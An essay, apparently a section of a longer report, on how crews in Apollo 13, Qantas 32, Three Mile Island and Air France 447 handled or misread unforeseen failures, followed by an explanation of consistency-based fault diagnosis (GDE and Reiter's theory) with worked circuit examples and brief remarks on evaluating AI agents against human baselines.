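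Lunney's team had also prepared procedures for supporting the command module from the lunar module, and had practised related emergencies for the three previous missions, but had never simulated this one. When Lunney asked whether the crew had a checklist for using the lunar module in this way, the lunar module controller said there was nothing on board, though his team had some procedures on the ground.

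The controllers therefore put together a response from parts of old plans. The list of equipment to turn off came mainly from a checklist for a lander stranded in lunar orbit. The method of aiming the spacecraft by sighting on the Earth came from the preparations for Apollo 8. Swigert had written the fuel cell shutdown procedure before the flight.

Even with this preparation, the controllers made mistakes under pressure. The checklist for starting the lunar module was written for a normal mission with plenty of time, so they used only 4 of its 59 pages and added their own instructions. They left a circuit breaker out of the instructions, which delayed automatic steering. For a few minutes, neither spacecraft could control which way it was pointing.

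Apollo 13 is therefore a weaker example of improvisation than its reputation suggests. Although the failure was outside the design envelope, several of the responses were only just outside it.

### Qantas 32's 650 damaged wires

Qantas 32 was an Airbus A380 flying from Singapore to Sydney with 469 people on board. Four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc burst in the left wing's inner engine. That family of engines had run for 40 years and 200 million hours without such a failure, according to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016).

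The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), describes how fragments damaged about 650 wires in two bundles, one along the front of the left wing and the other under the fuselage. The second bundle carried the backup wiring for some of the systems in the first, so a single burst disc disabled both. This was another common-cause failure, and the damage exceeded what the regulators' guidance on such bursts had assumed.

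The captain, Richard de Crespigny, immediately set the autopilot to hold the aircraft's height and direction. He expected the automatic throttle to reduce thrust, saw that it was not working, and pulled the levers back himself. He then asked the first officer to begin the procedures on ECAM, the aircraft's central monitoring display.

ECAM shows the crew a checklist for each fault it detects, most urgent first, and the crew normally finish one before starting the next. The pilots now had messages about the hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes, landing gear, fuel and all the engines. Some checklists they had already completed reappeared.

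The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to circle near Singapore while they worked, and kept reviewing that decision. They asked for 30 minutes and took about 50. They also insisted on staying within 30 nautical miles of the airport. The fuel system had become so hard to understand that the captain had prepared for the loss of every engine.

Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit: the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a captain training to assess other captains, and his supervisor. The captain and first officer flew the aircraft and worked through the checklists while the others gathered information and made calculations.

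The relief pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage. On the way, a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail camera's view on the entertainment system, which showed fuel streaming from the left wing. From the lower deck, the relief pilot could see the leak directly, along with damage to the wing.

### From what had failed to what still worked

At some point de Crespigny stopped trying to keep track of everything that was broken and began working out what the aircraft still had. *Learning from Success* quotes his book about the flight, in which he wrote that he was tired of reacting to ECAM and "inverted the logic". He told Flight Safety Australia that this meant building "basically a Cessna out of the parts that are left".

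He credited the idea to Kranz, whom he remembered telling the Apollo 13 controllers that he did not care what had gone wrong. Those words do not appear in the transcript of the first hour and a half. About eight minutes after the explosion, Kranz did ask, "What do you think we've got in the spacecraft that's good?" But he also kept asking what could be leaking, and when his shift ended he sent his team to search the recorded data for the cause.

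The Qantas 32 crew could work out what still functioned more easily than what had failed, because they had fewer things to consider. A diagnosis would have had to account for dozens of symptoms, some of them caused by cut wires. To land, the crew needed only enough lift, thrust, steering and braking, and a way to lower the wheels. They could check each of these separately without knowing which wires had been cut.

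After finishing the checklists, the pilots went through the aircraft's systems in this way. The slats on the front of the wings would not extend. The brakes and the panels that slow the aircraft on the ground only partly worked. The wheels would have to drop under their own weight.

The crew then tested what still worked. Before leaving the holding area, the captain switched off the autopilot and checked how the aircraft handled, and he did so again each time the crew changed its configuration for landing. If a new flap setting had made the aircraft hard to control, he would have found out while it was still high enough to recover. For the approach he set the two outer engines to equal thrust and controlled the speed with the inner right engine alone.

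### Whether the aircraft could stop

The crew also had to know whether the runway was long enough. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum permitted landing weight into a program for calculating landing distance. It returned no result because the distance was longer than the runway.

The pilots tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher. This time the program calculated that they could land with 100 metres to spare.

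A heavier aircraft should need more runway, so this looks backwards. The ATSB found the reason in the way the program added its safety margin. It multiplied the normal landing distance *D* by a factor for each failed system, *f*₁ to *f*₉. It also applied a margin *c* to allow for ordinary variation between pilots. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the margin to every factor:

distance = *D* × *cf*₁ × *cf*₂ × … × *cf*₉ = *c*⁹ × *D* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*₉.

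Above that weight, it applied *c* only once. With a 5% margin, for example, applying it nine times would add about 55% to the distance, rather than 5%. The difference would be small with one or two failures, but the program's designers had evidently not planned for nine.

The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the 4,000-metre runway. Airbus later calculated that it could have stopped in 2,300 metres with full braking throughout. The ATSB attributed most of the difference to the captain easing off the brakes once he could see that the aircraft would stop.

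The aircraft was still in danger after landing. Fuel was pouring from the left wing, one set of brakes had reached 900°C, and the outer left engine would not shut down because its control wires had been cut. The crew kept the passengers on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, then brought them down a staircase on the right. The first passengers left 50 minutes after landing. The engine ran for about three hours, until firefighters stopped it with foam.

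### Choosing which readings to believe

The Apollo controllers at first doubted readings that were true. The Qantas crew probably made the opposite mistake, although they stopped to check.

The A380 has two main hydraulic systems, green on the left and yellow on the right. ECAM displayed an instruction to disconnect two yellow pumps on the outer right engine, far from the explosion. If the crew did so, they could not reconnect the pumps in flight and would have only two engine-driven pumps left. As the first officer reached for the button, the captain asked everyone to think for ten seconds.

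The pilots checked the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed whether ECAM itself had failed, and decided that it probably had not. The captain reasoned that the pumps might be contaminated and might damage the last two, and that the aircraft could manage without them. The crew followed the instruction.

After the investigation, de Crespigny (2015) wrote in *QF32's Hydraulics, Apollo 13 and the "Fog of War"* that the yellow system had been working normally. The green system's reservoir turned out to be full, although the crew had watched it fall to zero on their display. He blamed the cut wires but admitted that this was a guess. Airbus told the ATSB that every ECAM message had reflected an actual condition of the aircraft. The two accounts may be compatible, since a cut wire is an actual condition and can trigger a warning about a working pump.

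The captain, de Crespigny (2012), told a reader in *QF32 Book* that his rule was never to act on a single indication. He looked for confirmation from related systems before starting a checklist. The hydraulic display and the ECAM warning normally use separate sensors, but the explosion had damaged much of the wiring and many of the computers behind both, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The relief pilot's view from the cabin window, like Lovell's from the hatch, did not depend on any wiring.

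Distrusting every warning would not have protected the crew either. During the approach they heard two alerts that the aircraft was low on energy, and the captain added thrust each time. Airbus later confirmed that both alerts were genuine.

Qantas's engineers in Sydney received the same flood of messages by data link and thought that ECAM had failed and needed resetting. They had more expertise than the pilots in some respects, but all their evidence came from the damaged aircraft's computers.

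### When to refuse a procedure

Several ECAM checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, which is normally a sensible way to rebalance an aircraft when fuel drains from one wing. But the procedure assumes that the tanks, pipes and valves are intact. The crew could see a leak and did not know what else was damaged, so they refused to transfer any more fuel in case it went into a holed tank.

The refusal left the aircraft's fuel unbalanced, and the crew could not be sure how much this would matter. Pilots later flew an A380 simulator with a range of fuel imbalances and rated the effect on handling as minor. The investigators also told de Crespigny that the fuel computers were too badly damaged for ECAM to have given valid guidance.

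The Apollo controllers were also reluctant to depend on a part they could not check. They could have brought the crew home about a day sooner by firing the service module's main engine, but the explosion might have damaged it. Another fast route used the lunar module's engine but required discarding the service module, which would have exposed the command module's heat shield to the cold for days. They chose a slower return using the lunar module's engine, which had already worked once since the explosion.

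Both crews generally kept to procedures. The ATSB concluded that the Qantas crew had managed the emergency in line with standard practice, and they completed most of the checklists. They departed from a procedure when they had a specific reason to think one of its assumptions was false. We know how they made these decisions mostly from their own recollections, because the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of audio and had overwritten the first part of the flight.

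### What a lone agent would lack

An AI agent could have read the A380's checklists much faster than the pilots, and would not have tired of the alarms. But an agent connected only to ECAM would have been in the same position as the engineers in Sydney. To find the fuel leak for itself, it would have needed the picture from the tail camera, which the designers had routed to the passengers' screens.

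It would also have had nobody to question it. Haise asked whether Houston really meant to shut down a fuel cell, and de Crespigny stopped his first officer's hand. Several copies of the same model would be a poor substitute for five pilots, because they might all misread the evidence in the same way. Kranz's and Lunney's teams could also divide the work, with one searching the records for a cause while the other looked after the spacecraft.

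Above all, the Apollo crew had people on the ground with working copies of their equipment. Backup astronauts could make a mistake in a simulator and try again, and engineers could test the air adapter without risking anyone's air supply. An agent could have a simulator too, if someone built it beforehand and the agent could still reach it. Qantas 32 lost its satellite voice link in the explosion, and its crew had to decide what to do without advice from the airline.

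## Three Mile Island and Air France 447: crews that misread the failure

Apollo 13's controllers at first blamed their instruments for a real failure, but they corrected the mistake in time. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 misread their failures too, and their responses wrecked the reactor and the aircraft. Both emergencies began with a fault that the designers had planned for and that should have done little damage.

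### A lamp that showed the command

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania used water to carry heat away from its reactor core. High pressure kept the water liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, held the pressure steady, and a relief valve at its top let steam out if the pressure rose too far.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, pumps elsewhere in the plant stopped, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened as it should. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A lamp on their panel led the operators to think it had closed. The official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, found that the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the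 signal to close. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's position.

Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a small disturbance could cause a damaging surge in pressure. Within minutes they sharply reduced the emergency flow.

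The level was rising because the plant was losing water. As steam escaped through the open valve, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. This new steam took up far more room than the water it came from, so it pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its coolant. About half of the core eventually melted.

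The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, because the operators' training and control room had prepared them badly. It cited a shift supervisor's testimony that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. With so many always on, a lit alarm gave the operators little information.

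### Two hours with the wrong picture

The operators had evidence against their theory. The pipe leading out of the relief valve was much too hot for a closed valve, but a valve there had already been leaking slightly before the accident, and they attributed the heat to that leak. They also could have run a simple test by closing the block valve, a second valve that could shut off the same pipe. Closing it would have had almost no downside.

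They closed it after 2 hours and 22 minutes. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the operators had run out of other ideas. Either way, they had not fully understood the failure, since they waited about another hour before restoring the emergency cooling.

Nothing had directly recorded the block valve's position, so investigators had to work out when it had been open or closed. The NRC's *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred* inferred this from changes in the slope of the reactor building's pressure chart and from temperature alarms on the relief valve's outlet pipe. The operators had access to both kinds of evidence during the accident, although the printer that listed the alarms fell hours behind.

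The same failure had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The engineer Devanney describes how the relief valve stuck open, the operators assumed it had closed, and the pressurizer level rose after the emergency pumps started. They too cut the emergency flow, but after about 20 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor was running at low power, and its core was unharmed.

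### Air France 447's lost speeds

Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs its last minutes from recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Just after 2:10 a.m., at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked all three of Air France 447's probes. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft. ECAM, the kind of warning display the Qantas 32 crew later had to interpret, listed some of these consequences but had no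 message identifying the speed readings as the cause.

The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61. The BEA's simulation showed that if the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in altitude.

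Instead he pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The investigators found his first pull fairly easy to explain, since he was startled and the ice had made his altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet. They were less sure why he kept pulling.

Air France's procedure for this fault was to turn off the automatic systems, then set a nose angle and an engine thrust known to keep the aircraft level. Both pilots noticed within about 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, in a scenario that produced no ECAM messages.

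Climbing used up the aircraft's speed. Leaving aside thrust and drag, an aircraft that climbs a height *h* slows from *v*₁ to *v*₂, where

*v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*.

The A330 was flying at roughly 240 metres per second. By this formula, a climb of 3,000 feet, or 914 metres, would slow it to about 199 metres per second. So the pilots could have told from the altimeter that they were losing speed, even though they could not trust the speed readings.

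The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. The other co-pilot then went back to looking for the fault and switched the flying pilot's display to a different set of sensors. The original set was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

### A warning that stopped in the stall

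A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep for it to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a recorded voice began repeating "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls set full thrust and kept raising the nose.

He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The noise of the air and the shaking seemed to fit that explanation, and he later said, "I have the impression we have speed." He pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The guidance bars on his display had also reappeared, with an instruction to climb.

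The stall warning then became misleading. The A330's computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stops. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. An AI agent that relied on the warning to check its actions could have made the same mistake.

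The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, just as the stall warning stopped for the first time. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything. He had missed the climb, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and he had less than three minutes to work out why. He never identified the stall either, and the crash killed everyone on board. In the last recorded moment, the aircraft was moving down about as fast as it was moving forward, with its nose still 16 degrees above the horizon.

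The BEA doubted that the Air France 447 crew could still have recovered when the captain arrived in the cockpit. The original fault was within the design envelope, but in under a minute the crew had put the aircraft into conditions in which no one had tested it.

### Thirteen crews who kept flying

The investigators also studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. All 13 stayed within their safe limits, including one that had no valid speed for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews held their altitude to within about a thousand feet.

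Yet the BEA found no sign that any of these crews had followed the procedure. Four crews did not correctly identify the fault. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and many pilots who described similar events said they had thought it inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing. The crews got through by holding the aircraft steady or descending a little until the readings returned.

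Because such flights ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed the procedure was an adequate defence and did not notice that crews were not using it. The BEA chose the 13 flights for their available data, so they can't be used to estimate a survival rate. They do show that the Air France 447 pilots were not unusual in failing to diagnose the problem. Those pilots differed from the other crews in how they handled the controls without a diagnosis.

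### Why a first explanation survives

At Three Mile Island, the operators explained each new sign without giving up their first belief. This is usually called fixation, and it can happen even when each explanation is reasonable.

Suppose the lamp leads an operator to put the odds at 50 to 1 that the valve is closed. Four more signs then appear, each four times as likely if the valve is open. If the operator weighs each sign separately against the original belief, the odds are still more than 12 to 1 that the valve is closed, so the operator dismisses each sign as a leak or a bad gauge. But if the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds that the valve is open by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. The odds are then about 5 to 1 that it is open.

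Fixation can also begin with a single light. Flight Safety Digest (1999) describes a commuter flight approaching Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, in December 1994, when a brief change in the load on an engine lit an ignition light. The captain wrongly assumed that the engine had failed and then handled the aircraft badly, and 15 of the 20 people on board died. The crash prompted Sallee and Gibbons's *Inappropriate Crew Response (PSM + ICR)* (1998), a study of accidents in which pilots responded wrongly to a single harmless engine malfunction.

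Air France 447 fits the pattern less well. Its pilots seem to have had no settled explanation, and the flying pilot alternated between correcting for flying too fast and for flying too slowly. They might have done better with a wrong explanation if it had led them to hold the aircraft level.

The new supervisor at Three Mile Island may have prompted the closing of the block valve. If so, he had the advantage of not having spent two hours explaining the signs away. The returning captain on Flight 447 was also a newcomer, but he arrived after the useful evidence had gone and had no time to ask what had happened. Someone running an AI agent could get a newcomer's view by giving a second copy the raw readings without the first copy's conclusions, though both copies might misread them in the same way.

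An easy test can also end a fixation without anyone having to change their mind first. The operators could have closed the block valve and watched the pressure while still believing that the relief valve was shut.

### Surprising pilots on purpose

Accident reports can't show how common these mistakes are, but simulator studies can help. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the pilots "frequently struggled or made critical errors" when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. The summary doesn't give the number of errors, but the contrast suggests that the pilots had learned the familiar drill better than they had learned to recognise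 the fault.

A Dutch experiment tested whether varied, unpredictable practice would help. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten of them knew what would fail and repeated the same runs. The other ten got varied failures in a mixed order and had to identify the first failure in each pair themselves. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls.

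Both groups then flew a surprise flight in which one engine slowly lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Because the groups were small, the true success rate after predictable practice could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, but the gap between the groups is too large to attribute easily to chance.

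The benefit did not clearly extend to a different kind of fault. In another surprise flight, the speed display gradually fell below the aircraft's true speed, and the groups did not differ significantly. The pilots who identified the problem took about two minutes on average. Flight 447's readings failed much more suddenly, but its crew had less than one minute before the stall. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, without making them better at diagnosis in general.

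Surprise can also impair pilots' responses. The European aviation regulator, EASA, warns that a startled pilot may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a more recent simulator study, found that pilots who were more startled responded more slowly to sounds in a second task. That might help explain why a crew would not heed a stall warning, although the link disappeared when the researchers compared whole scenarios, which also differed in workload.

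An AI agent would not be startled in this way. But it could struggle as much as the 747 pilots did with unfamiliar versions of a familiar emergency if it had seen each failure in only one form during training.

### What an AI agent should have to beat

There is a strong case that people are the best safeguard available. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period, and credits much of the fall to pilot training. Better aircraft must account for some of it. But when ice blocked the probes on those 13 other flights, the automatic systems disconnected and the pilots kept the aircraft safe, usually without the procedure meant to help them.

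The case against relying on that record is that people treat Haynes and de Crespigny as typical, when they show only what pilots are capable of. In February 2009, less than four months before Flight 447, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 also pulled the nose up in a stall, overriding an automatic system that was pushing it down, and the aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York. Pilots who perform perfectly in a rehearsed emergency may do much worse when the same emergency looks different, so routine checks overstate how well they would handle a surprise.

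The fairest human baseline is therefore an ordinary working crew that does not know what is coming and faces the same simulated failures as the agent, with the same instruments. One simulator study described by the Flight Safety Foundation used a suitable scale. Researchers put 20 active airline crews through a failure modelled on Flight 447 and graded them from 1 (losing the aircraft) to 5 (excellent handling and diagnosis). A grade of 3 met the FAA's standard for an airline pilot.

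The choice of people to compare an agent with matters. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, compared the two groups in sudden wind changes and with unreliable speed readings, and concluded that airline pilots need more practice at flying by hand and handling unannounced faults. Recent practice matters too. In the Dutch experiment, groups given different half-hour training had success rates of 20% and 90%. If developers train an agent on thousands of varied failures, comparing it only with pilots who have rehearsed a few predictable ones would favor the agent.

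A trial should also compare the agent with doing nothing, because an agent could outperform these crews and still make things worse than if no one had acted. At Three Mile Island, the automatic pumps would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running. On Flight 447, leaving the controls alone for the first half-minute would have been better than what the pilot did.

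## The General Diagnostic Engine: finding faults from a model of the machine

The operators at Three Mile Island spent two hours fitting each new reading to their first explanation. A computer program can avoid this by working out every combination of broken parts that would be consistent with all the readings. De Kleer and Williams described such a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), and had tried it on digital circuits. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter independently worked out the logic behind the same method, which researchers now call consistency-based diagnosis.

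An engineer describes only how each part of the machine works and how the parts connect. When the machine malfunctions, the program finds which parts it must assume are broken to make the description agree with the readings. The engineer does not have to list the ways a part can fail, so the method ought to handle failures nobody foresaw.

### Describing only how things work

Reiter contrasted this with programs that store experts' rules of thumb, such as MYCIN, an early medical program. A typical rule might be that when a machine shows a certain symptom, nine times out of ten a certain part has failed. Such rules don't help with a failure that no expert has seen.

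Other programs store a list of the ways each part can fail, such as an electronic gate's output sticking at 0, and look for the failures that would produce the readings. Williams (2010), in *Mode Estimation and Model-based Diagnosis*, a lecture for engineering students, warned that these lists are usually incomplete. If a part fails in a way that isn't on its list, the program may wrongly rule that part out as the cause. He used four of NASA's Mars missions to illustrate how often failures are new.

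GDE doesn't need to know how a part behaves when it breaks. Its description of a multiplier specifies only that a working one outputs the product of its inputs, so a broken one may output anything. The same description therefore covers a multiplier that has overheated, has a manufacturing defect or was damaged by a blow.

The drawback is that GDE also accepts bizarre failures as explanations. De Kleer and Williams's next program, Sherlock, used lists of known failures but also gave every part an "unknown" state, in which the part could do anything. Williams's example has three inverters in a row, each of which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. With an input of 0, the last one should output 1, but it outputs 0. Each inverter may be working, stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or in the unknown state. That gives 64 combinations, 42 of which fit the readings. Sherlock can rank the familiar failures as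 more likely without ruling out a new one.

### Conflict sets and hitting sets

In Reiter's theory, a system has a list of COMPONENTS and a system description, SD, which is a set of logical statements about how the components behave and connect. The statements use the expression AB(*c*), meaning "component *c* is abnormal". For a multiplier *m*, the description would include

if not AB(*m*), then output of *m* = first input × second input.

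The observations, OBS, are further statements, such as "this output is 10". If SD and OBS contradict the assumption that every component is working, at least one component is broken.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. Formally, {*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ} is a conflict set if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(*c*₁), …, ¬AB(*c*ₖ)}

is inconsistent, where ∪ means "together with" and ¬ means "not".

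A diagnosis is a set of components, Δ, that removes the contradiction if we assume that everything in Δ is broken and everything else works. Formally,

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(*c*) for each *c* in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(*c*) for every other *c*}

must be consistent. Δ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do. Without that condition, "everything is broken" would nearly always count as a diagnosis. A minimal set need not be the smallest one available, so a pair of components can be a diagnosis even when some other single component is one too.

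Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Every conflict set contains at least one broken component, so a diagnosis has to include a component from each. And if a set Δ of components includes at least one from each conflict set, the components outside Δ do not contain a complete conflict set, so they could all be working.

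The definition has lasted. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still builds on Reiter's version of it.

### Three multipliers and two adders

Both papers use the same small circuit as an example. It has five inputs, with the values 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and five components:

- M1 multiplies the first and third inputs to give *X* = 3 × 2 = 6.
- M2 multiplies the second and fourth to give *Y* = 2 × 3 = 6.
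- M3 multiplies the third and fifth to give *Z* = 2 × 3 = 6.
- A1 adds *X* and *Y* to give the output *F*, which should be 12.
- A2 adds *Y* and *Z* to give the output *G*, which should also be 12.

A technician measures *F* = 10 and *G* = 12.

The prediction that *F* is 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Since *F* is 10, they cannot all be working, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict set.

The reading at *G* is correct, but it leads to a contradiction that a person could easily miss. Suppose A1 and M1 are working. Then *X* is 6 and *F* is 10, so *Y* must be 4. If M3 works, *Z* is 6, and if A2 works, *G* must be 4 + 6 = 10. The technician measured 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working, and {A1, A2, M1, M3} is another conflict set. A2 or M3 may therefore be faulty even though *G* is correct.

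GDE builds the diagnoses one conflict at a time. After the first conflict, {A1, M1, M2}, there are three candidates: {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. The second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, also contains A1 and M1, so {A1} and {M1} remain. It does not contain M2, so GDE has to add one of its components to {M2}. Adding A1 or M1 would be redundant, because each explains both conflicts alone. That leaves {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

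The four diagnoses are therefore {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. In the last two, M2 outputs 4 instead of 6, which makes *F* too low, and another fault happens to bring *G* back up to 12.

### Ranking the diagnoses and choosing a measurement

Suppose each component has a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others. The chance that A1 alone is broken is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The chance that only A2 and M2 are broken is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.000097, which is 99 times smaller. The figures below cover only the four minimal diagnoses, with their chances scaled to add up to 100%. They also include the values each diagnosis implies for the three points inside the circuit.

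| Diagnosis | Chance | *X* | *Y* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 49.5% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M1} | 49.5% | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A2, M2} | 0.5% | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 0.5% | 6 | 4 | 8 |

GDE also counts larger combinations of faults, such as A1 and M3 both being broken, which lowers the chance of each of the top two candidates to 47.8%.

The technician can now measure *X*, *Y* or *Z*. GDE chooses between them using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the diagnoses have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

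*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

The result, in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the correct diagnosis. For the four diagnoses in the table, it is 1.08 bits.

If the technician measures *X*, there is a 49.5% chance of getting 4, which leaves only {M1} and no uncertainty. There is a 50.5% chance of getting 6, which leaves {A1} as the favourite at 98% and an entropy of 0.16 bits. The expected entropy after measuring *X* is

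0.495 × 0 + 0.505 × 0.16 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The same calculation gives 1.00 bits for *Y* and 1.04 for *Z*. Both are poor choices because the two likely diagnoses predict the same value at each point. GDE's own scores, which include the larger combinations, rank the measurements in the same order, with 0.28 for *X*, 0.94 for *Y* and 0.97 for *Z*. A score of 0 is ideal, and 1 means the measurement is useless.

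GDE looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing every possible sequence would take too long. It also needs access to points inside the circuit. A technician at a bench can put a probe almost anywhere, while a crew in flight has only the sensors the designers installed.

De Kleer and Williams ran this example with two faults. M2's output was 2 too low, and A2's was 2 too high, which hid the error in *G*. GDE measured *X* and got 6, which raised the probability of {A1} to 94%, even though A1 was working. GDE then measured *Y* and got 4, so M2 had to be broken. Measuring *Z* raised the probability of the correct diagnosis, {A2, M2}, to 97%.

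They suggested that a program could stop measuring once a diagnosis reached a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a mistake would be serious. At 0.9, GDE would have stopped after measuring *X*, and the technician would have replaced a working adder. GDE's figure of 94% was still correct, because about one case in seventeen with those readings has another cause. Whether the technician should act on it depends on how serious a mistake would be, as in the threshold rule that doctors use.

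### Why the search grows so fast

With five components there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations of working and broken ones. Draphys, Abbott's engine program, had about 40 components, which gives 2⁴⁰, or roughly 1.1 trillion, combinations.

GDE saves work by storing only the minimal diagnoses, since adding more broken parts to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis that fits. De Kleer and Williams found that the effort then usually grew with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. But there can still be many minimal diagnoses. If a machine has ten conflicts, each involving three parts, and no part is in more than one conflict, then each minimal diagnosis contains one part from each conflict. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, minimal diagnoses from 30 parts. An explosion that damages many systems at once, as on Qantas 32, can produce conflicts like these.

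Finding minimal diagnoses is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm guarantees a running time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of parts. In practice, programs look for the most probable diagnoses and ignore any that are far less probable than the top one. That makes sense for routine repairs, but a failure outside the design envelope is often one that the designers thought very improbable, so the program may stop before reaching it.

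Reiter's algorithm builds a tree of possible diagnoses and cuts off unnecessary branches to speed up the search. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson found that it could also cut off correct diagnoses. One rule closed a branch because another branch led to the same diagnosis, and a different rule could then remove that other branch. For the sets {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, the minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}, but Reiter's algorithm could lose {a, b}. The corrected version lets two branches share a result, so removing one branch does not remove the result.

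The mistake affected only searches that used conflict sets larger than necessary, so it did not apply to GDE. But it shows that a method with a proof can still miss diagnoses because of an error in one of its steps.

### A wire that was not on the diagram

GDE can handle any misbehaviour of a listed component, as long as the list of connections is right. De Kleer and Williams stated explicitly that, when troubleshooting, they assumed the model was correct and treated every disagreement between it and the machine as a fault in the machine.

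*Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) had already shown how diagnosis could go wrong when no single broken part explained a machine's errors. Davis's program diagnosed an electronic adder made of six one-bit stages. Given 21 and 19, the adder output 36 instead of 40. The program found three parts that could have caused the error, two of the stages and an input wire. In a further test, the adder was given 1 and 19 and output 4 instead of 20. The parts that could have caused this second error were a different stage and a different wire, so no single broken part could explain both results.

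All the parts were working. A splash of solder had joined two neighbouring pins on a chip and created a connection that was not on the circuit diagram. In this type of circuit, when two wires touch, a 0 on either one pulls the other down to 0. Each wire had spoiled the other's signal in a different test.

Davis's program first assumed that only one part was broken, which led to a contradiction. It then dropped the assumption that the diagram was complete and looked for pairs of wires whose values fitted this pattern. It found two pairs, but a map of the board showed that the wires in each were too far apart for a splash of solder to join them. A more detailed diagram gave four more possibilities, two of them between neighbouring pins, and two further tests identified the right one.

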